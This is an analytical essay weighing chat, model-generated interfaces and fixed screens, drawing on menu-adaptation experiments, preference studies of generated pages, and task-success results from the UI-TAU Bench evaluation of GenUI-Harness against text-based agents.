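Often people don't know what they want to ask until they have tried a few things. Reddy draws on David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's 1994 study of Tetris, in which expert players rotated the falling pieces on the screen because that was easier than imagining the rotation. Kirsh and Maglio called moves like this epistemic actions, meaning actions taken to make thinking easier rather than to get directly closer to the goal. Dragging a loan slider back and forth is another example. In a chat, the borrower has to put each experiment into words and wait for a reply, so they will probably try fewer.

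Reddy estimates that applying a simple filter takes 5.2 seconds by typing a request and 0.5 seconds by clicking. Fifty operations of various kinds would take about eight minutes in a chat and one minute in a graphical interface. These numbers come from general models of how fast people type and point, not from watching anyone analyse data.

Reddy's figures also leave out the time it takes to generate the interface. They show a click saving about eight seconds on average, so a page that took a minute to generate would make up that time after about seven adjustments. A borrower with two sliders will easily make that many. The traveller who sets four controls once and presses a button may not, and would be better off with a form that appears quickly, such as one the host draws from its catalogue. The figures also exclude the time the model takes to answer each chat message, and counting it would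 shift the comparison back towards the page.

Reddy also worries that describing a chart in order to ask about it may damage the user's memory of the chart. In experiments that Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler published in 1990, people who described a face they had seen were later worse at recognising it, and several laboratories have since confirmed the effect. Applying the finding to charts is speculative, as the paper acknowledges, because a face and a sales chart are very different things to remember.

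People can explore with a spreadsheet or any calculator with sliders. A borrower who finds a well-tested loan calculator that handles fees, variable rates and early repayment should use it. Exploration is a reason to generate a tool only when no such calculator exists, or when finding it and typing in the offers would take longer than generating one.

### Needs too rare for a product

The one argument unique to generated applications is their low cost. Software is expensive to design and build, so companies make it for needs that many people share. If a tool costs $20,000 to build and only forty people want it, each would have to pay $500. A model can make a rough version for the price of answering one request, so it can serve the enormous number of tasks that each matter to very few people.

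Jakob Nielsen makes this case most enthusiastically in *Generative UI from Gemini 3 Pro*. He distinguishes individualisation, which means designing the interface itself for one person when they need it, from personalisation, which adjusts what a shared product shows each person, as TikTok does when it chooses videos. Nielsen thinks personalisation has mostly failed outside TikTok and a few shopping sites. He calls the product of individualisation "cheap, disposable UI", which people use once and throw away.

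As a test, Nielsen asked Google's AI Mode to show how human limitations affect the usability of computers. It produced a small simulator that demonstrated three usability guidelines. Nielsen found it decent, though perhaps not ideal for teaching a course. A company probably wouldn't pay designers and programmers to build that simulator for sale.

Interfaces can sometimes be individualised without a model that writes code. Henley, who also wants AI to create whatever interface suits the situation, mentions research by Jeff Huang on phones that could enlarge their buttons when they detect that their owner is jogging. Developers can write that rule once for everybody, but they can't write one for every question that somebody might want a simulator to answer.

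Nielsen uses the long tail to answer the objection that human designers do better work. In Google's rating study, pages that experts had made for a specific request narrowly beat the generated ones. Nielsen replies that nobody can hire an expert for every question, so the fair comparison is with the best existing website, which the generated pages beat easily. This reply seems right for rare needs, but it doesn't help with common ones, where the best existing software may be an airline's booking page or a bank's loan calculator that experts have spent years on.

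Nielsen accepts that the study was limited to questions such as how to prepare a home for an earthquake and did not cover the design of a product like Excel or Netflix. Nielsen expected AI to overtake human designers on the simpler problems by late 2026. This forecast assumed that AI's design skills would improve about as fast as its other abilities, which Nielsen called a guess.

Some of the supporters' examples aren't really from the long tail. Siegler imagines uploading a pile of documents and getting a "2027 Tax App", but filing taxes is among the most common chores, and companies already sell software for it. Siegler's point about new devices is better. Apple has struggled to persuade developers to write apps for its Vision Pro headset, so even common tasks lack good software on it. A model that could build an interface for any service would make up for the missing apps.

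Pathak (2026), in *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI*, tested whether the feature could replace dedicated apps for four everyday uses and concluded that it was not ready. This is a harder test than the long-tail argument needs to pass, because good apps already exist for everyday uses. Pathak had more success with Anthropic's Claude, which made share-portfolio dashboards and a budgeting tool that Pathak still tinkers with. Neither is disposable in Nielsen's sense, and some people may want software made for them that they can keep.

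A generated tool can give borrowers the loan comparison without requiring them to know the payment formula. Defenders of fixed software could answer that spreadsheets already serve the long tail, and that someone who knows the formula could build the comparison in perhaps half an hour. But most borrowers don't know it, and Brockman would say that they shouldn't have to.

But without that knowledge, the borrower can't easily tell whether the tool is right. Suppose the model leaves out the credit union's $600 fee. The page would look just as convincing, and the credit union would appear cheaper than the bank at every position of the slider. A borrower who wanted a fixed rate and planned to repay after two years would choose the credit union and pay $86 more than at the bank.

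## The case for chat, fixed screens and mixtures

A generated application suits the loan comparison unusually well, but many requests don't need one. Someone who asks whether the bank opens on Saturday needs one sentence, and a clerk who enters forty loans a day already has a screen for the job.

### Chat as the default

Anyone who can send a text message can use a chat and ask for things that no designer planned for. For example, the traveller who wants to move Friday's flight can also ask whether they can bring their cat.

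Typing also works well for awkward corrections. A user can change the date, the number of seats and the price with one message: "Make it the week after, and my mother is coming too." If the model had made a form for one passenger, it would probably have to make another.

Chat also works where a page is inconvenient. Someone dragging a suitcase through an airport can talk to an agent more easily than set four controls on a small screen. Since September 2026, OpenAI has let people use plugins, its connections to outside services, in spoken conversations. In late October it began letting some American subscribers text their "dot", an agent that keeps working between conversations, from their phone's messaging app. But speech is a poor way to compare six departures with different prices, and OpenAI's voice feature also puts written responses in the chat.

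Plain text also suits screen readers, the programs that read a display aloud to blind people, because the words come in order. A generated seat map might be sixty unlabelled squares, so a blind user couldn't tell which seat was which.

Chat also creates a record automatically. Suppose the traveller typed "only if the difference is under $50" and the agent accepted a difference of $80. The traveller can copy both messages into a complaint. A slider's position is lost unless the software saves it. According to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT* (2026), some of ChatGPT's interactive components, such as checklists, can keep their state when the user refreshes the chat, but not across chats.

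A chat message that says "I've moved your flight" doesn't prove that the airline changed the booking. Long conversations are also hard to search by eye, which may be why ChatGPT's web version now adds a table of contents to chats with five or more responses (Business Today, *OpenAI quietly adds secret gesture to ChatGPT app and new navigation features*, 2026). Forms can leave a record too. GenUI-Harness already sends the user's choices back to the agent as plain data, so a host could print "Tuesday, 18:10, seat 14C, voucher" in the conversation. The need for a record is therefore a weak reason to avoid forms, though it is a reason to write every submission into the chat.

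OpenAI is also testing a partial remedy for the empty text box. In October its coding tool, Codex, began suggesting a next message to some subscribers, who can accept it with the Tab key and edit it before sending. This gives them something to recognise, though one suggestion offers far less choice than a page of controls.

### Fixed screens for repeated work

Mark Neely, a business adviser, makes the case for fixed screens in *When the agent draws the screen* (2026), a short essay about Google's A2UI format. Neely argues that people will not want a new interface for the work they do all day, and should not get one, because "muscle memory beats novelty". Neely expects generated interfaces to win "at the edges", in one-off tasks, occasional forms and questions for which nobody built a screen.

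Changing a flight is an occasional task for some people and daily work for others. A traveller who does it twice a year has probably forgotten where the airline put everything. The airline's telephone staff do it every day and know without looking where the fare rules are, so a page that moved the rules each time would slow the staff down.

A fixed screen also lets people help one another. An experienced colleague can tell a new one that the waiver code is under the third tab, and a help desk can guide a caller through a page they both know. If every customer has a different page, the help desk first has to find out what the caller is looking at. Printed instructions and training videos also work best when everyone has the same screen.

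Testing a fixed screen takes less work for the same reason. The airline can check its booking page once for all customers, using a screen reader, a keyboard with no mouse, and very large type. When one customer finds a fault, the repair helps all later customers. The design firm Punchcut, which sells work on generated interfaces, warns that a model with too much freedom may produce something inaccessible, but also sees a chance to serve people whom standard screens never suited. Both points seem right, and a component catalogue reduces the risk because developers can test each date picker and button in advance, though the model may still put them in a confusing order.

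However, a familiar interface is not always a good one. Neely points out that software companies use the interface to sell their products and defend them against competitors. People learn the screens and build their workflows around them, which is enough by itself to make switching painful, so a bad screen can stay in use for decades.

Fixed screens also change when their owners redesign them. In July 2026, OpenAI patched ChatGPT's desktop app after users objected to its new design. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *OpenAI patches ChatGPT desktop after user backlash over its recent redesign* that the update restored conversation history, synced chats across devices and made it simpler to switch modes. The fair comparison is therefore between fixed screens that change every few years, for everybody at once, and generated screens that may change with every request.

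### Experiments with menus that rearrange themselves

Researchers began measuring the drawbacks of unstable layouts long before language models could write interfaces. They mostly studied menus, where a program can easily move popular items to the top.

Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989), in *Dynamic versus static menus*, gave 63 people 24 tasks. For twelve tasks the menu items stayed in a fixed order, and for the other twelve the program kept the most frequently chosen items at the top. People who started with the changing menus were significantly slower on the first twelve tasks than people who started with fixed ones. On the second twelve, the type of menu made no difference. Most participants (81%) preferred the fixed menus.

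The alphabetical order of the fixed menus may explain this result, since it let newcomers work out where to look. A list ordered by popularity gives no such help to someone who doesn't know what is popular. Muscle memory is a less likely explanation, because people were slowed down most when they were new to the program and had little to remember.

Fifteen years later, Findlater and McGrenere's *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* reported a more detailed experiment with 27 students. Each menu had a top section for four favourite items. In the static version, the researchers filled it with the four items the task would require most often. In the adaptive version, the program kept changing the four items based on what the student had chosen often or recently. In the adaptable version, students could fill the section themselves.

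The researchers took the sequence of selections from an office assistant's use of Microsoft Word over 20 weeks, but replaced the labels with words such as "Paris" and "Cider" so knowing Word would not help. With each menu, students made 200 selections, took a break, and made the same 200 again. During the break, they could arrange the adaptable menu. The table shows the average time for the second round and how many students put each menu first in two rankings.

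| Menu | Time for 200 selections | Preferred overall | Most frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 307 seconds | 4 | 10 |
| Adaptable (arranged by the student) | 319 seconds | 15 | 1 |
| Adaptive (rearranged by the program) | 332 seconds | 8 | 15 |

The static menu was faster than the adaptive one whichever menu students tried first. The gap was 25 seconds over 200 selections, or about an eighth of a second each, and the number of errors hardly differed. The static menu was also an ideal one, because Findlater and McGrenere knew in advance which items the students would need, which real designers rarely do. The adaptive menu seems to have been faster than an ordinary menu. In the first round, students took 354 seconds with it and 411 with the adaptable menu, which worked like an ordinary menu with no favourites because nobody had arranged it yet.

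A good arrangement that then stays fixed can save much more time. Sears and Shneiderman introduced the top section for favourites in *Split Menus* (1994) and reported that split menus cut selection times by 17 to 58% in two workplace studies.

In *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (2006), Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues tried to explain why some changing interfaces succeeded and others failed. They built an extra toolbar for Word that copied useful commands and left the originals where they were. In a test, eight expert users were faster with the toolbar than without it. They used it for 93% of the commands available in both places when it predicted the next command correctly 70% of the time, and for 81% when it was correct 30% of the time. Gajos and colleagues attribute the toolbar's success to the rest of the interface staying the same. They suspect that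 frequent changes hurt the adaptive menu of 2004 by making it hard to predict.

In a 1985 experiment, Saul Greenberg and Ian Witten got good results from a telephone directory that restructured itself drastically. The directory had over a thousand entries, so people probably never learned where each name was and lost little when the entries moved.

These results apply only partly to screens generated for a single use. A borrower comparing loans for the first time has no learned layout to lose, so their case is closer to the telephone directory than to Word. But they also can't benefit from practice, since each page is new to them. The 1989 result may be more useful here, because it suggests that newcomers need an order they can work out, such as departures listed by time.

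The experiments apply more directly when a model generates a new page for a task that the same person repeats. The measured delay of an eighth of a second per selection is probably too low for that case, because only four items at the top of each menu could change in the experiments. A page that moves the payment choice from top to bottom, renames it and turns a list into a slider disrupts much more than any change they measured.

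### Letting the model choose the format

ChatGPT now chooses the format of each answer. OpenAI's product manager Aarush Selvan told reporters that for everyday tasks such as planning a trip, "the most helpful answers aren't just text".

Choosing between chat and a generated interface for each request seems to offer the advantages of both, provided the model can predict when interactivity will help. The wording of a request is often a weak clue. Someone who asks "What would a $20,000 loan cost me?" might want one figure or might be about to spend an hour comparing offers.

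A simple calculation shows how good the model's judgement has to be. Suppose a borrower who wants to explore will make 20 adjustments, and each saves eight seconds compared with typing, as Reddy's estimates imply. A page then saves 160 seconds. If p is the chance that the borrower wants to explore, and w is the extra time the page takes to appear, generating it saves time on average when

```
p × 160 > w
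```

p has to be above 37.5% if the page takes an extra minute, but only above about 3% if the host can draw a form from its catalogue in five extra seconds. A model with poor judgement therefore does much less harm when its forms appear quickly. The calculation leaves out the annoyance of an unwanted form, which may matter more to people than the lost seconds.

Users also need a way to overrule the model. Wheatley (2026) reports in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* that users can ask for an interactive version of an answer at any time. Digital Matters says they can also switch to a simpler style on the web. It found no separate switch for workplace administrators to control this style, although administrators on Enterprise plans can turn off access to GPT-6 Sol altogether.

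The menu experiments support giving users this control, since most students preferred the menu they could arrange themselves. But five of the 27 failed to arrange it usefully, and four of those five had tried it before seeing either of the other menus. Findlater and McGrenere concluded that making customization easy isn't enough and that people may need examples. Similarly, someone who has never seen an interactive loan comparison is unlikely to ask for one.

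The assistant could always answer in text in the usual place and put any generated interface beside it, like the extra toolbar in Word. Mistakes would then be less disruptive, because a person who doesn't want the interface could ignore it. ChatGPT's plugins can already open panels and sidebars next to the conversation.

Developers can also decide in advance which tasks get a generated screen. Punchcut recommends considering one when the user wants something more like an object than a paragraph, such as a plan or a dashboard, or when a company has data that its customers can't yet act on. It advises caution when a process must look identical for everyone, or when the team can't yet define what the model may generate. Deciding in advance makes the product more predictable than letting the model decide each time. But it suits an airline better than a general assistant, whose developers can't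 sort every request beforehand.

Neely would also keep certain steps fixed inside generated screens. Before deploying an agent, a company should list what customers must see before they agree to anything, because it can't leave disclosure, consent and confirmation to "whatever layout the agent finds tidy". For the flight change, the airline could require every version of the page to show the total price and refund terms, followed by a standard confirmation. The model could still arrange the departures around the traveller's noon meeting.

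### Agents that do the work themselves

If Brockman got his wish for "almost no interface," much of this dispute would be unnecessary. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of chat-based systems, "They won't get much better—maybe even worse," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6*. The article also described OpenAI's bet on agents that carry out long tasks. In 2026, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that GPT-6 Astra brought agents closer to doing complex professional work on their own.

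On this view, a form is a workaround for software that lacks information about its user. An agent with access to the traveller's calendar, past bookings and vouchers could find the noon meeting, pick the usual aisle seat and use the voucher that expires in March. Like an executive with a good human assistant, the traveller wouldn't have to fill in a form. They would send one request and get one confirmation.

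But a good assistant still asks before spending $300, because past trips don't show whether saving $90 is worth a 6 a.m. departure this time. A standing instruction such as "rebook me if it costs under $50 and I can still make the meeting" may be enough for cheap changes that the traveller can undo, but someone still has to give that instruction.

OpenAI's dots have the same requirement. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own, and the dot can bring results back for review. More capable agents may even need larger interfaces for checking their work. In October 2026, OpenAI let GPT-6 Pro divide a task among several agents, and users can open each completed task to see what an agent did. People may therefore enter fewer details and spend more time reviewing. A traveller approving an itinerary for six people still needs to see it, and a long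 message, a standard page and a generated page would each have the same strengths and weaknesses as they do now.

### Where the views part

Most people on every side accept that a short question deserves a short answer and that nobody should redesign a clerk's screen every morning. They disagree on six points:

- How much weight a person's preference deserves. People may like a generated page more and still do worse with it. In the 2004 experiment, 23 of 27 students preferred a menu other than the static one, which was the fastest on average.
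- What counts as speed. A form can save several exchanges and still lose if it takes a minute to appear. Practice favours fixed screens, so a test with first-time users may give a different answer from one with staff who do the task every day.
- Whether a person can verify the result. Supporters of generated applications think visible assumptions and controls make errors easier to find. Sceptics worry that a polished page hides them.
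- What makes an action safe. Some people trust a model's judgement of each request, and others trust a button that somebody has tested. Neely's mandatory steps would help with a generated button only if the software behind it enforces them.
- Whether a host can contain model-written code. Someone who trusts the sandbox can accept open-ended generation. Someone who doesn't may still accept a declarative interface.
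- Who should control the design. Generated screens could free the traveller from a booking page that the airline designed to sell seat upgrades. They could also give the same power to the company that runs the assistant, and the traveller would have no standard page to compare with what they were shown.

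## Whether people prefer generated interfaces

In studies by Google and a Stanford-led team, people preferred generated pages to chat answers in between 69% and 91% of side-by-side comparisons. But that lead shrank to about ten points when people judged answers to their own questions, and an experiment that compared generated apps with a fixed app found no clear difference.

### Google's rating study

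Leviathan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt: a generated page, the model's usual formatted answer, a plain-text answer, the top Google search result, and a page that a freelance web developer built for that prompt. Raters saw two responses at a time and chose one or stayed neutral. Two raters judged each result.

The team used two sets of prompts. For the first, it took a random sample of 100 from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and removed eight that it thought might be nonsensical or sensitive. For the second, it chose 100 prompts to represent people looking for information, ranging from "Marie Curie" and "Lychee!!" to a request for a two-week honeymoon plan in the Greek islands. The table shows how often raters preferred each side. The remaining judgements were neutral.

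| Generated page compared with | LMArena prompts: generated / other | Information-seeking prompts: generated / other |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's page | 35.3% / 50.0% | 30.0% / 55.5% |
| Formatted chat answer | 82.8% / 13.9% | 90.5% / 6.5% |
| Top search result | 90.0% / 6.7% | 73.5% / 19.0% |
| Plain text | 97.0% / 3.0% | 95.5% / 3.5% |

According to the paper's summary, the generated pages were at least comparable to the experts' work in 50% of cases. That figure combines wins and neutral judgements on the LMArena prompts. The equivalent figure for the other set is 44.5%.

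The experts were 18 freelancers, who earned $100 to $130 a page and spent about three to five hours on each. They could use AI tools but couldn't ask what a prompt meant. Their guidelines, much like the model's instructions, prioritized interactivity and discouraged "walls of text", which made the comparison between the experts and the model fairly even. But nobody asked the experts to write the best short answer to a question, so the study can't show whether a page was the right response.

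About ten of the information-seeking prompts explicitly asked for a game, a tool or a web page, such as a maze generator or a colouring app for six-year-olds. A text answer could hardly win on those prompts, but they don't explain the result. Even if the generated page won all of them, excluding them would only lower its share against formatted chat from 90.5% to about 89%.

Raters also preferred the top search result to the formatted chat answer, by 52% to 44% on the LMArena prompts and 60% to 36% on the others. They may therefore have preferred the generated page to chat partly because they like web pages in general.

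Raters saw pages that the researchers had generated and stored beforehand, so they didn't have to wait the minute or two that generation often took. Leviathan and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not account for speed. A rater who prefers an interactive page about fractals to five paragraphs of text may, at home, read the text and move on before the page is ready.

A study of chatbots suggests that leaving out the wait may not favour the generated page. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed blind votes on a chatbot-comparison site run by the French government. The site sometimes displayed an answer as the model wrote it and sometimes showed a stored copy all at once. The same texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters also called the instant copies superficial or incorrect more often.

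Among answers that appeared gradually, people did not choose slower ones noticeably more often, but those who had waited longer for the first exchange were less likely to ask a second question. Nobody has shown that this carries over from text to pages. If it does, Google's raters might have liked the pages even more if they had watched them being built, but might then have used the feature less because of the wait.

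In August 2026, Google began adding generated tools to AI Overviews. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages* covered the launch and cited the 90% and 73.5% wins over the top search result. Both numbers come from the study above, so they are not new evidence about the tools people now see in search. The article notes that Google evaluated its own feature and that the LMArena prompts resemble chatbot requests more than searches.

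The 73.5% is therefore the more relevant figure for search, but it has gaps. The raters judged only one search result, whereas someone who dislikes the top result can click on the second. Also, none of the 100 information-seeking prompts asks for a financial calculator, although Search Engine Journal counts mortgage calculators among the website tools that Google can most easily reproduce. The people who run such calculators are the most worried about the launch, and they can't learn much from this figure.

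### Prepared questions and people's own

Chen and colleagues, the Stanford-led team whose system turned a question about learning the piano into a practice tool, recruited 428 judges in the United States. All had at least a bachelor's degree and regularly used AI chatbots. Each pair of responses was compared by three judges, and the majority decided. The 100 prompts covered ten subjects. Half the prompts were under 15 words, and the other half were more detailed.

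Anthropic's Claude 3.7 built the pages, revising each one up to five times against a list of criteria it had written for that request. The pages beat Claude 3.7's chat answers by 84% to 12% and answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o by 69% to 30%. The "72% improvement" in the paper's summary is the difference in percentage points between 84% and 12%.

The second comparison is fairer. In 26% of its chat answers, Claude had also produced an artifact, a separate document or small application next to the text. The researchers removed these artifacts to keep the chat condition text-only, so those answers were missing part of what Claude had produced for the user.

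The judges also compared the responses on seven separate qualities. Against GPT-4o, the generated pages led on all of them, but by very different margins:

| Quality | Generated page | GPT-4o chat |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 80% | 13% |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | 70% | 24% |
| Usability | 65% | 28% |
| Fit with the request | 57% | 32% |
| Ease of learning | 55% | 35% |
| Clarity of information | 54% | 38% |
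| Efficiency for the task | 54% | 41% |

The overall preference of 69% is well above the scores for fit, clarity and efficiency, so the pages' looks probably pulled it up.

People preferred the generated pages most often for data analysis, at 93.8%. The rate was 87.5% for both business strategy and translation, and 70.8% for questions about building websites and apps. It fell to 50% for advanced questions about AI and machine learning, which the researchers attributed to text being good enough for mathematical explanations. With only ten prompts per subject, a few different votes would change this ranking. The high score for translation is surprising, since a translation is itself text.

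Judges preferred the generated page 80% of the time for longer requests and 73% for short ones. Chat did well on basic "how-to" questions. One judge preferred the chat answer about a high-school mathematics curriculum because it set out the steps clearly, and another said that most people already know how a chatbot works.

When judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned appearance and engagement, which accounted for 23% of the points they made. Organisation of information and mental effort came next, at about 15% each. Of the comments about mental effort, 78.5% favoured the generated page. One judge comparing plans for training healthcare workers said the page broke a complicated subject into manageable steps. Only 59% of comments about relevance and efficiency favoured the generated page.

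The second test deserves more attention than the first. The researchers asked 76 people for five questions each that they would typically put to a chatbot, had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer every question both in text and as a page, and showed people the answers to their own questions. People preferred the generated page for 193 questions (50.8%) and the chat answer for 156 (41.1%), with 31 ties.

The lead may have shrunk so much because people can tell when an answer to their own question misses what they wanted. The change of model may also have played a part, since Gemini 2.5 Flash built these pages and Claude 3.7 built the others. Preferences also varied more than the averages show. About 30% of participants chose the page for at least four of their five questions, and about 18% chose chat as consistently. A product that always or never generated a page would therefore displease one of these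 groups.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones write much better pages. In Google's study, raters clearly preferred pages from each newer Gemini model to those from its predecessors. But text answers have improved too, and ChatGPT now puts charts and working controls inside them. Researchers running a new study would find it hard to separate chat from generated interfaces. The percentages from 2025 shouldn't be read as estimates for today's products.

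### Another generator and a fixed app

Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested DuetUI, a system that builds an interface in stages and adjusts it to what the user does. If someone planning a trip starts editing the accommodation and looks for guesthouses, DuetUI fetches guesthouses and redesigns that part of the screen without needing a typed request. The 24 participants, aged 18 to 31 and recruited through campus social media, each did three everyday tasks with DuetUI and the same three with Stitch, a Google tool that generates interface designs from a conversation.

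DuetUI scored 73.65 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and Stitch scored 63.5. Participants were no faster with DuetUI, but they rated their satisfaction with its interface higher, at 3.96 out of 5 against 3.54 for Stitch, and 20 of the 24 said they would use DuetUI in daily life.

DuetUI and Stitch both generate interfaces, so this study doesn't show whether people prefer generated interfaces to chat. The comparison was also uneven, because Stitch designs an application while DuetUI is meant to complete the task. One participant complained that Stitch "just designs a program for you", which is its purpose but doesn't much help someone who wants to plan a trip.

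The participants' complaints may be more useful than the scores. One said that DuetUI made simple tasks more complicated, and another that its structure spoiled the pleasure of casual browsing. Predictability was among their lowest ratings for its AI, at 3.08 out of 5, though still higher than Stitch's. One participant praised DuetUI for producing consistent interfaces, and another said it would be "quite unnerving" to see a completely different one every time they opened their phone. Some participants mistook the system's simulated data for factual errors. One said that the incorrect information had destroyed their trust and that it would be hard to win back.

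A better comparison for a generated app is an app that people designed beforehand. *Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 300 people who wanted to walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. Sixty got a fixed tracking app, similar to Apple Health. The other 240 got an app that Claude Sonnet 5 generated for their goal. For half of the 240, the model was also given the person's interests, and half could ask for changes.

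The generated apps showed no effect relative to the fixed one on any of the main outcomes, which the researchers had registered before collecting data. But the apps that used people's interests and didn't allow changes ranked highest on every self-reported measure, including satisfaction and willingness to adopt the app. This suggests that whether an app uses their interests may matter more to people than whether a model generated it.

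Being able to revise the app made no detectable difference. Among people who could revise, those who made more revisions rated their apps lower. They may have become frustrated with revising, or they may have revised more because their apps were worse to begin with. Either way, how often people customise a generated interface would be a poor measure of how much they like it.

### A chatbot and a factory dashboard

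Participants preferred chat for some purposes in a small study of industrial decisions. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, gave 20 people the data of an imaginary factory. Participants used two interfaces: a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, and a commercial dashboard from Zerynth with charts and tables. With each, they looked up a fact and solved a problem, such as working out which cutting machine would save the most energy if it powered down automatically. People had designed the dashboard in advance, and no model generated any part of it.

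Afterwards, participants said which interface they would choose in different circumstances:

| Circumstance | Chatbot | Dashboard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed is important | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| A direct answer is needed | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| The task is complex | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Analysis is needed | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Confidence is needed | 0 | 18 | 2 |

No one chose the chatbot alone when they needed to be confident. But when the researchers asked which interface they had felt more confident in during the study, eight people named the chatbot, eight the dashboard and four both. People apparently felt sure enough of the chatbot's answers for an exercise, but not enough to rely on it alone when confidence mattered.

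The interviews help explain this. Participants trusted the dashboard because they could see the underlying figures and how they were related. Some asked the chatbot the same question again to see whether the answer would change. Several wanted to use both together. One said that an overview helps when you don't yet know what to ask, and a chatbot is better once you do.

None of the tasks had consequences, and 18 of the 20 participants had a background in computer science. They were also new to the dashboard, and some got lost in it. Factory managers who had used it for years might have chosen it for speed too.

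The dashboard that received 18 votes displayed the factory's data directly, so those votes shouldn't be counted as votes for generated interfaces. A model could generate a page with the same charts but type in the numbers itself, perhaps wrongly, and the page would look equally trustworthy. In Chen and colleagues' study, 86.5% of comments about credibility and professionalism favoured the generated page, even though many judges said that both responses answered the question reasonably well. Those judges were responding largely to presentation, while the dashboard's users valued access to the data.

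### Reasons to discount the ratings

Most of the evidence in favour of generated pages comes from people who didn't have to complete a task with them. When Chen and colleagues' judges rated efficiency, they were predicting how well a page would work for somebody who did. For example, a judge might rate a form for moving Friday's flight as more efficient than six messages, and have no reason to notice that one of the departures on it doesn't exist. A traveller using the form would find out at the airport. The DuetUI and factory studies are stronger in this respect because their participants completed tasks, but neither compared a generated interface with chat.

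Novelty could bias the ratings in either direction. An animated timeline is more fun the first time than the twentieth, and people who see a handful of pages don't learn how tiring it is to find their way around a new one every day. But the participants who judged answers to their own questions had never used such a system before, and some might have come to like it with practice. DuetUI's participants spent about 45 minutes on six tasks, and Ahmed and colleagues measured everything at the end of a single session. So the studies measure first impressions, which affect whether people try a feature much more than whether they keep using it.

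Even a lasting preference wouldn't show which interface serves people better, because people can prefer a slower one, as they did in the 2004 menu experiment. Preference still matters somewhat, because people are entitled to use software they enjoy, and a borrower who likes playing with a loan calculator may examine more options. When changing a flight, though, most travellers would presumably give up a little enjoyment to be sure of getting the right one.

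Most of these tests were run by the developers of the system being tested, who also chose what to compare it with. Google's developers wrote for a brief that demanded interactivity, Chen and colleagues removed Claude's artifacts from the chat answers, and Xu and colleagues compared a system that completes tasks with one that designs screens. Each choice is disclosed in the papers and has a reasonable explanation, but most of them favour the new system, and other researchers might have chosen differently. These choices could easily account for a lead of ten points, but they are unlikely to account for one as large as 83% to 14%.

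### A better study

The flight change would make a good test. Researchers could randomly assign travellers to a chat, a generated form or the airline's existing page, and connect all three to the same test copy of a booking system. The same model would run the chat and generate each form while the traveller waited. *When Interfaces Speak* used a small version of this approach. Six reviewers used interfaces that a model generated live and judged whether the wait was acceptable. For the text condition, another model converted each interface into text so that both versions contained the same information.

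Travellers would rate their interface twice, once after submitting a flight change and again after learning which flight they were actually on and what they had paid. If ratings of the generated form fell sharply the second time, the first ratings had depended too much on appearance.

The study would also need to last for weeks. After trying all three interfaces, people could choose one for each new task, and the researchers would record their choices for the second and tenth tasks. The researchers would also have to ask about problems instead of waiting for complaints. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) showed ten people pages from Claude and asked what they would change and whether they would bother to request it, because people often keep such preferences to themselves.

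A single question about satisfaction would hide differences in what people want from an interface. *AlignUI* (2026) collected 720 preferences from 50 people to generate interfaces that suited them better, and it separates predictability, efficiency and the freedom to explore possibilities. A borrower comparing loans might care most about exploring, while a traveller with a noon meeting might care most about predictability. Studies should also include people who use screen readers, since Chen and colleagues warn that generated interfaces may create barriers for them.

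A study needs many participants to detect a small preference. If 55% of people really preferred the generated form and 45% the chat, researchers would need about 780 people, each making one choice, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. The test with people's own questions found a lead of about that size, but its 380 judgements came from only 76 people.

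## Whether tasks get done faster and more often

Generated forms reduce the number of exchanges a task takes, but it is less clear that they save time. The main study of them counted exchanges but did not measure time, and the studies that timed people tested somewhat different tools.

### A test that checks the final record

The largest test of task success comes from *When Interfaces Speak*. Its researchers built UI-TAU Bench, a set of test tasks covering ten services, including flight booking, bank accounts, medical appointments and car rental. Each service has a small database and tools for reading and changing it. For each task, the researchers picked a customer and a goal, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 worked out a tool call that would achieve the goal. Running that call produced the correct final database. Claude then wrote the customer's request, leaving out several details that the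 tool call needs.

GenUI-Harness, the two-agent system described earlier, can ask for those details only once. The tool agent can make up to five rounds of look-ups before the other agent, the coder, writes the form, and up to five more before the single tool call that changes the database.

An attempt succeeds only if the whole database matches the correct one at the end. If the agent moves the traveller to the right Tuesday flight but puts them in the wrong seat, the attempt fails. It also fails if the agent makes every requested change correctly but also cancels the return flight.

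The researchers gave each system three attempts at each of 300 tasks and restored the database every time. They report Pass@3, the percentage of tasks that the system solved at least once in three attempts, and Avg@3, the percentage of all attempts that succeeded. The table shows Pass@3 for seven of the nine models, first with GenUI-Harness and then with three agent frameworks that talk to the customer in text.

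| Model | GenUI-Harness | smolagents | mini-swe-agent | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9.33% | 10.67% | 11.67% | 13.67% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54.33% | 51.67% | 43.33% | 43.33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.67% | 30.00% | 50.00% | 40.33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 56.00% | 48.33% | 43.33% | 42.33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.00% | 35.67% | 35.67% | 35.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.33% | 48.00% | 47.67% | 40.67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.67% | 44.67% | 40.00% | 43.33% |

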